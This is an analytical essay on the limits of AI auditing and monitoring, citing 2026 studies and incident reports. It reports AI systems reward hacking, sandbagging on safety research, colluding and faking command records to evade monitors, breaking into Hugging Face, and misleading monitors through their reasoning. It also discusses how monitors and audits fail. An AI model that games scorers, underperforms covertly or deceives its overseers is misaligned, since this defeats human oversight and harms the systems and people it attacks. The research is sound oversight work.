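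The saboteurs' bad aim was open, so this audit did not test what happens when a saboteur hides its aim or when the auditor and saboteur share the same wrong standard. Treutlein and colleagues call it a basic case and suggest testing saboteurs that hide their aim next.

### Auditors from the same family

In AuditBench, an Anthropic model audited models built from Meta's. Companies more often use their own models to audit their new ones, so it matters whether a model from the same company is a worse auditor than one from another company. Models from one company tend to share errors, as the multiple-choice tests showed, and *Chain-of-Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 305 models that also suggests this.

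The experiments with planted aims can't show whether a model would detect a flaw it shares with a related model, because the researchers planted the aim in one model after the two had separated. In Dietz and colleagues' study, the original Llama caught 46.1% of the exploiting answers, while the altered model caught none. Treutlein and colleagues measured how often their saboteurs committed sabotage by asking the model from which they had made them, and it recognised the sabotage well enough to tell saboteurs from harmless versions. A flaw from the models' shared training would be in both the auditor and the model under audit.

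Models of the same family can find each other's errors. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), separate sessions of Claude Fable 5 checked an analysis by another model of the same family. The analysis had described the control group in a trial run as clean. One session read the full record and found that this was false, which led to a correction before the main experiment began. Another session found that the program for reading the data had missed some of it. A careful second reading could expose both errors by a standard that the analyst also accepted. The researchers warned that audits within a family "share priors", and they had GLM-5.2, a model from a different family, repeat two of the main analyses.

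A proper comparison would have AI auditors from several companies examine the same flawed models, including some whose flaws arose before their model family split into separate models. Hall and Thompson, who published a study of AI auditors in October 2026, say they are only beginning to test whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company.

### Auditors that read agents' logs

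In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) studied a different task, in which the auditor reads the long records an AI agent leaves of its actions and reasoning, and doesn't need to question the agent. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had collected such records from agents doing programming and research tasks, and people had labelled some of the records for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson gave the records to several models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

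The misbehaviour in the logs is mainly reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a better score) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). In one log of reward hacking, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program for a contest problem and instead altered the scoring function so that every submission would pass. When the auditors were allowed to wrongly flag 5% of innocent logs, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

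How useful such an auditor is depends on how common misbehaviour is. Suppose 1% of 10,000 logs contain sandbagging. An auditor with these rates will flag 80 of those 100 logs and 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 14% of the flagged logs will contain sandbagging. If only one log in 1,000 contains it, the share falls below 2%. Someone would have to read about 500 logs without sandbagging to find eight with it, and the auditor would miss two more. Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors aren't suitable where it is important to catch nearly every case.

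Auditors are better at estimating how common misbehaviour is. In the example with 10,000 logs, the auditor flags 5.75% of them. If *p* is the share of logs that contain misbehaviour, then 0.80*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.0575, which gives *p* = 1%. But this works only if the false-alarm rate is known precisely. If it were 5.5% instead of 5%, the same number of flags would mean that *p* was only about a third of 1%. The rate has to be estimated from logs that people have labelled, and it may change when agents do different work.

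The sandbagging was mostly planted, because METR had typically produced it by instructing a model to do badly and then deleting the instruction from the record of its reasoning. The reward hacking was closer to natural misbehaviour, and people supplied the labels. Among the three kinds of flaw, both resemble a concealed objective, or at least conduct that the agent could recognise as against the rules. The o3 log includes an explicit statement that the altered function would fool the official scorer, which an auditor could object to by ordinary standards.

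Hall and Thompson quote METR's warnings about the AI analysts it used to investigate a large incident that July. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose log it was reading. This suggests that when an agent's conduct is less clear-cut, an auditor may accept its reasons for a bad decision even without sharing its aim, because the log presents the decision from the agent's point of view.

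### From planted aims to natural ones

The success rates in these experiments apply to aims that researchers chose because they were plainly bad. The auditor agrees that sabotage and secret loyalties are bad, and in most cases the model does too, at least in the sense that it has learned to hide them. A shared wrong standard is harder to plant. Researchers would have to give the model and its auditor the same mistaken view, and keep an answer key written by people who don't hold it. For example, they might train both on ratings from users who enjoy flattery, then compare the auditor's verdicts with what later happened to people who took the model's advice. None of the audits described here did anything like this. Li and colleagues' variation with the hard questions comes closest, and in that case the honesty training followed the model's mistaken belief.

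The auditor in AuditBench reliably found flattery, one of the behaviours tested, through ordinary conversation. This is encouraging for detecting flattery in another company's model. But the auditor hadn't gone through the training that made the target flatter people, and it had been told that something was wrong. The testers who thought GPT-4o seemed slightly off had not been told this. A developer auditing a new model also doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and may dismiss a pleasant manner as harmless.

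Planted aims may also make auditing look harder than it is. Most researchers train their models to hide what they planted, whereas a natural flaw may appear openly in almost every conversation. The success rate for natural flaws could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for planted aims. Failures are easier to interpret, because if an auditor often misses a secret loyalty that it would itself condemn, its report of finding no problems can't certify a model's values.

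Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied models' ordinary behaviour instead of planting objectives. They measured how twelve models behaved in nine sets of tests and asked each model to predict its own behaviour. In the sycophancy test, for instance, they recorded for each school or university subject how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. They then checked whether the model could identify the subjects in which it gave in more often.

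The models mostly couldn't predict their own behaviour. The average correlation between a model's predictions and its behaviour was 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match. It rose to 0.24 when Blandfort and Pawar showed the models the exact test questions. But predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched a model's behaviour about as well, at 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves matched it better, at 0.35. A model's account of itself therefore seems to be mostly a general theory of how AI assistants behave. The three most advanced models in the study predicted their own behaviour no better than the smaller ones.

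The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, the models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When asked how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure, Llama 3.3 70B answered 0% for every subject.

This is compatible with the finding by Vaugrante and colleagues that models rated themselves more harmful after bad training, because the two studies tested different kinds of knowledge. A model may recognise that it has become drastically worse without knowing in which situations it gives way to a user. Ordinary flaws are more like those in Blandfort and Pawar's tests, since they vary between situations and no sudden change makes them noticeable. Blandfort and Pawar say they couldn't fully distinguish models that were ignorant of their behaviour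 from models that were unwilling to admit it. In either case, the self-reports are uninformative to a developer who relies on them.

Another approach is to infer a model's objectives from its training without asking the model. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, compare answers to the same prompts from copies of a model saved at successive points during training. Another model generates plain descriptions of what is changing, such as "answers become more concise". The method keeps the description that best accounts for the rewards the answers received, then repeats the search on the rewards still unexplained. The resulting lists accounted for more than 90% of the behaviour of several widely used reward models. One list included an unintended change, a growing willingness to discuss illegal acts.

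This method could expose a mistaken standard that the model sincerely holds, because it depends on what the training rewarded, not on the model's approval. Applied to the flattering model, it might list "agrees with the user" or "praises the user's work". Models still write and check the descriptions, so they could miss a trend or give it a more favorable name, such as "is supportive". A person also has to decide which items on the list are faults, and at OpenAI in April 2025, such an item might have looked like a success.

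## What deployed systems and their developers' reports show

When researchers plant an objective in a model, they can score an audit by whether it finds that objective. Developers who check a model in ordinary use don't know what the check should find, so they have to score it against something else. Anthropic, OpenAI and METR all published accounts of such checks in the second half of 2026, and how much each check proves depends on what it was scored against.

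### Claude's ratings of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude rate the safety of its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the user may be asking for something harmful, what kind of harm it is and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more words. The idea builds partly on OpenAI's confession training.

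Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that "a stronger prompted classifier" flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and has helped the company improve its other classifiers. These discoveries are better evidence than the percentages, because people can confirm misuse by looking at what the users did, whichever model flagged it.

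In self-assessment, Claude looks for bad aims in users, not in itself. Its training probably taught it to condemn aims such as breaking into a hospital's computers, so when a user asks for help with this, Claude can judge the request by a standard that the user's aim hasn't corrupted. This makes misuse a favourable case for a self-check, so a high score at detecting it is little evidence that Claude's own values are right.

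The 78% is a rate of agreement between two models, because the classifier used as the reference is itself a language model prompted to look for harm. If this stronger classifier is also a Claude model, the two may overlook the same kinds of harm, as related judges often did in the tests with known answers. Even with an unrelated classifier, the percentage leaves out every harmful conversation that the classifier missed. So even if everything the classifier flags is harmful, the share of all harmful conversations that self-assessment catches depends on how many the classifier catches.

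| Harmful conversations the reference classifier catches | Lowest possible share for self-assessment | Highest possible share for self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78% | 78% |
| 90% | 70% | 80% |
| 50% | 39% | 89% |

The share is lowest if self-assessment misses everything the classifier misses, and highest if self-assessment catches all of it. People could narrow the range by reading a random sample of conversations that neither flagged, but the sample would have to be large. If one such conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 30,000 will contain about three harmful ones.

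As with the auditors that read agents' logs, even a 1% false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones when misuse is rare, so reviewers need the priority scores to decide where to start. If the classifier also determines what counts as a false positive, some apparent false alarms may be real misuse that only self-assessment detected, and the scoring would count these most useful detections as errors.

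Zhang and colleagues argue that self-assessment improves as models do, because the model that has the conversation also assesses it. This is plausible for misuse, since a model that can write sophisticated attack code should also be better at recognising a request for it, whereas a separate classifier falls behind unless someone keeps upgrading it. But greater ability would not necessarily lead a model to abandon a mistaken standard. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, stronger models made fewer errors but were more likely to stand by the ones they made.

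Self-assessment can also fail for the same reason as Claude's original decision to help, because whatever persuaded Claude is still in the conversation when Claude assesses it. If a user passes off an attack as an authorised security test and Claude believes the user, Claude will probably help and then rate the conversation harmless. Anthropic uses self-assessment as one of several layers of defence, which is appropriate for a check with this weakness.

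### A risk report with a review by Claude

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. One of the eight claims in its argument is that it is "very unlikely" that the models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Four arguments support this claim, based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way it trained these models, and the results of its alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only a conclusion of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

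Combining the four arguments helps only to the extent that they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models presumably came partly from earlier alignment assessments, so a flaw that such assessments can't detect would leave two of the four arguments looking sound. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken both arguments.

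The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. Anthropic asked it whether the draft risk report misrepresented or omitted what the company knew, or redacted too much. Claude began the 24-minute review by pointing out its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's work. Mythos 5 was apparently reviewing an assessment of itself, since the risk report covers models "other than Mythos 5 and Model 2" in a separate subsection.

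Claude checked the draft against Anthropic's internal records, which were a reasonable standard for this question. If Claude finds that the draft contradicts an internal message, a person can read both and confirm it without trusting Claude. A finding that the draft is accurate is weaker evidence, because a model with a concealed objective would have a reason to overlook anything that incriminated it. Claude's opening disclosure of its conflict doesn't help settle the matter, because a well-behaved model and a model imitating one would both make it. The comparison also covered only what Anthropic knew. A flaw that nobody at the company had noticed would be missing from both the draft and the records, so the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

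Anthropic seems to have given the review little formal weight. It isn't one of the eight claims, and it comes after the overall risk assessment.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report, and the reviewers call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public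 version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic and METR gave the same verdict for different reasons. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low" and chose a higher one only to reflect uncertainty. METR's reason depends on the models' abilities, not their values, and developers can measure a model's abilities by giving it tasks with known answers, provided it isn't hiding what it can do. But this reason weakens as models become more capable, and a developer would then need the evidence about values that Jurkovic and colleagues found inadequate.

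METR had much better access for another review of the same report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold and concluded that the company had understated the speed-up. The reviews addressed different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how much access helps. Still, a reviewer who sees only a company's report can find weak reasoning in it but is unlikely to find what the company left out.

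### AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. They targeted Hugging Face to look for clues about how that program worked.

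The agents believed that a model would read the record of their actions to check whether they had solved the task in the permitted way. At least a fifth of them showed a clear interest in falsifying that record, and some found a way to appear to run one command while running another. About 7% of the records contain such fakes. The fakes that investigators found were small trials and easy to spot, and OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to defeat. But anyone who investigates such agents from their records is relying on evidence that the agents wanted to alter.

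Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long. They couldn't read all this, so they had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol look for patterns and select passages for people to examine. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't always emphasise the most important findings. The investigators checked samples by hand where they could, but elsewhere they had to rely substantially on the agents' analysis.

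Several of the analysts' errors were slips. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two collections of records and reported them. A search for faked commands found 96 records but missed several others, including the record of the agent that started the main message board.

A more troubling error concerned an agent that used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the code look harmless. The AI analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had another AI analyst review the episode, and its answer was even further from the truth. It said the first account might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

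Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that either analyst was lying. The episode looks more like the result of a shared wrong standard, in which approval from fellow agents excuses an attack on somebody else's computers. One episode can't establish this, and the analysts may have absorbed the attitude of the agent they were reading about, a tendency that Hall and Thompson also noted. Either way, running the same model again didn't correct the mistake, but a person who judged the episode by ordinary standards did.

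GPT-5.6 Sol was also a doubtful choice of analyst because it was one of the models under investigation, and 122 of the records came from its own agents. METR (2026) had tested the model before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. Wijk and colleagues say they couldn't rule out deliberate deception by their analysts and aren't confident they would have noticed it.

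Their findings were more reliable where they could check them against evidence that didn't come from the analysts. They drew 100 random messages from the message board, looked for the action that had produced each one, and concluded that their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI also gave them the exact times of 20 actions so they could test their method of estimating the rest. Both checks were small and concerned questions with definite answers, and nobody had a similar record for checking whether an agent had been deceptive.

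Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. They also say that without AI, an investigation of this size would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

An agent's explanations can strongly influence a checker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real systems during hacking tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error gave Claude access to the real internet. According to software tester Keith Klain's *Confidently Incorrect* (2026), the report found that an AI monitor flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it could read Claude's reasoning, which treated the surroundings as simulated, and about 50% when it saw only the commands and their results.

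In both cases, the monitor had the evidence it needed but disregarded it because of Claude's mistaken explanation. Claude risks the same error when it assesses itself, because it has to read its own side of the conversation. Hiding the reasoning from a monitor would prevent this error but cause others, because an agent's reasoning is sometimes the best evidence against it, as when o3 wrote that its altered function would fool the scorer. A developer could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and have a person review the cases where the verdicts differ. At least one verdict in each of those cases is suspect, because what the agent believes about a system doesn't change whether the system is real.

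### A model that did worse work on safety research

OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without admitting it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

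This comparison uses the metamorphic relation that the quality of a model's programming shouldn't depend on what the programming is for. The developer doesn't need to know how well the model could have done or ask it whether it was trying. A model that held back equally on both kinds of work would show no gap, which is the usual weakness of such relations.

A monitor that examines one piece of work at a time has little chance of noticing such a difference. If the monitor initially puts the probability that the model is holding back at 10%, one failure raises it to only 10.6%, because most attempts fail anyway. A developer would need about 490 independent items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size by the usual statistical standard. Seeing the model discard a working solution would be better evidence than its scores alone, but someone would have to read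 closely to notice it.

The damage could be hard to see. Suppose a model could build a monitor that catches 80 of 100 incidents, but holds back and builds one that catches only 50. The developer would see fewer alarms, just as it would if the monitored models had started to behave better. A good test with planted incidents could distinguish the two cases, but not if the same model writes the test and includes only incidents the monitor can catch. In the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, the saboteur disabled a monitor by emptying its lists of warning signs, which anyone who opened the file could see, but a monitor that is only somewhat worse than it could have been contains no such obvious sign of sabotage.

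In September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a plan to track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour in its models. It came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI can disclose only the misaligned behaviour it has noticed.

### What outside assessors can add

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) divides the company's methods into three groups. Static evaluations put a model through a fixed set of test situations, monitoring covers its behaviour during training and use, and in adversarial auditing someone tries to bring out bad behaviour. Two limits OpenAI discusses under static evaluations are external validity, meaning whether results carry over to real use, and models' awareness that they are being tested. Both concern whether a test captures the model's normal behaviour.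 A test can do that perfectly and still pass a model that flatters, if the people who wrote the test thought the flattering answer was a good one.

In November OpenAI also agreed to let outsiders examine its models and methods from within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert the mechanisms that keep them aligned or under control. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory,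 will assess how well the alignment evaluations themselves capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

Transluce's task comes closest to providing the missing validation, because its staff will examine whether OpenAI's tests measure the right thing. An outsider also has less reason than the developer to want a model to pass. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, the people who weighed testers' doubts against users' approval were also trying to launch the product.

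Working inside the company also lets assessors examine models earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere a model runs, and that testing the model alone can't reveal those procedures.

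The agreements leave OpenAI with a good deal of control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week pilot. OpenAI pays Transluce nothing, but it provides the computing power, approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions, and the full version of its report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under its own agreement, Apollo may not publish what employees tell its team unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

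Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism but welcomes the pilot because OpenAI undertook it voluntarily and the assessors are credible. He is less impressed by Goodfire's role, which he thinks resembles contract work for OpenAI.

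In the Hugging Face investigation, the outside investigators depended on OpenAI for records. OpenAI first gave them about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps, it supplied 1,196 records chosen by a simpler and broader search. Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's cooperation, and the new records greatly improved their report. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

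Outsiders may also share tools with the developer. METR's staff were independent of OpenAI, but they used OpenAI's model to read most of the evidence. If every assessor relies on the same few companies' models to search records, four organisations may provide far fewer than four independent checks, much as Kohli's nine judges provided about two. Assessors can reduce this risk by having another company's model repeat part of the work, and by having people read randomly chosen passages rather than ones a model selects.

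Shared assumptions are harder to remove. Apollo will ask whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, so it takes those intentions as the standard. A model that flatters users because its training rewarded flattery isn't subverting anything. Some of Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI does bear on this kind of flaw. Apollo says this work showed that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for. An assessor can detect that change by comparing the model's answers with the user's instructions, which the grader didn't write. If the users, the grader and the assessor all like the same bad answer, the comparison won't reveal the flaw.

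### Incidents that no check caught

A request from outsiders can expose a failure before they have examined anything. Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 records of hacking tests for break-ins like Claude's, and they found three. According to Anthropic, the search missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access. The company found those records in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January.

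Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million records that the scan selected. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding the known incidents again is a real test because the right answers are known, but there are only four of them. A search with just a 47% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about one time in twenty. The four incidents were also similar. They all happened in tests from the same outside partner with the same kind of configuration error, so a search could be excellent at finding such cases and poor at finding others. Misbehaviour that left no sign of internet access would never have reached Claude for review.

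A developer could estimate how many incidents two checks both missed by counting the incidents that both found. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, with two catches in place of the two checks. Suppose they catch 40 fish, mark them and put them back, and later catch another 40. If 32 of these have marks, the first catch included about 80% of the fish, so the lake contains about 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50.

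A developer can estimate the total number of incidents from the overlap between two checks, but the estimate is reliable only if the second check is as likely to catch incidents the first missed as those it caught. Suppose there are 100 incidents, and each check independently catches 80% of one group of 50 but cannot recognise the other 50. Each check then finds 40 incidents, 32 of which both find, so the developer estimates a total of 50 (40 × 40 ÷ 32). Together the checks have found 48, so they seem to have missed only two incidents when they have actually missed 52.

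Records of deployed systems include only the failures that a check, a person or an accident revealed. We know about GPT-4o's flattery because users complained after OpenAI's own evaluations had looked good. If the flattery had been mild enough for users to enjoy, there would have been no incident to investigate, and OpenAI would have had their approval as evidence that the update was a success.
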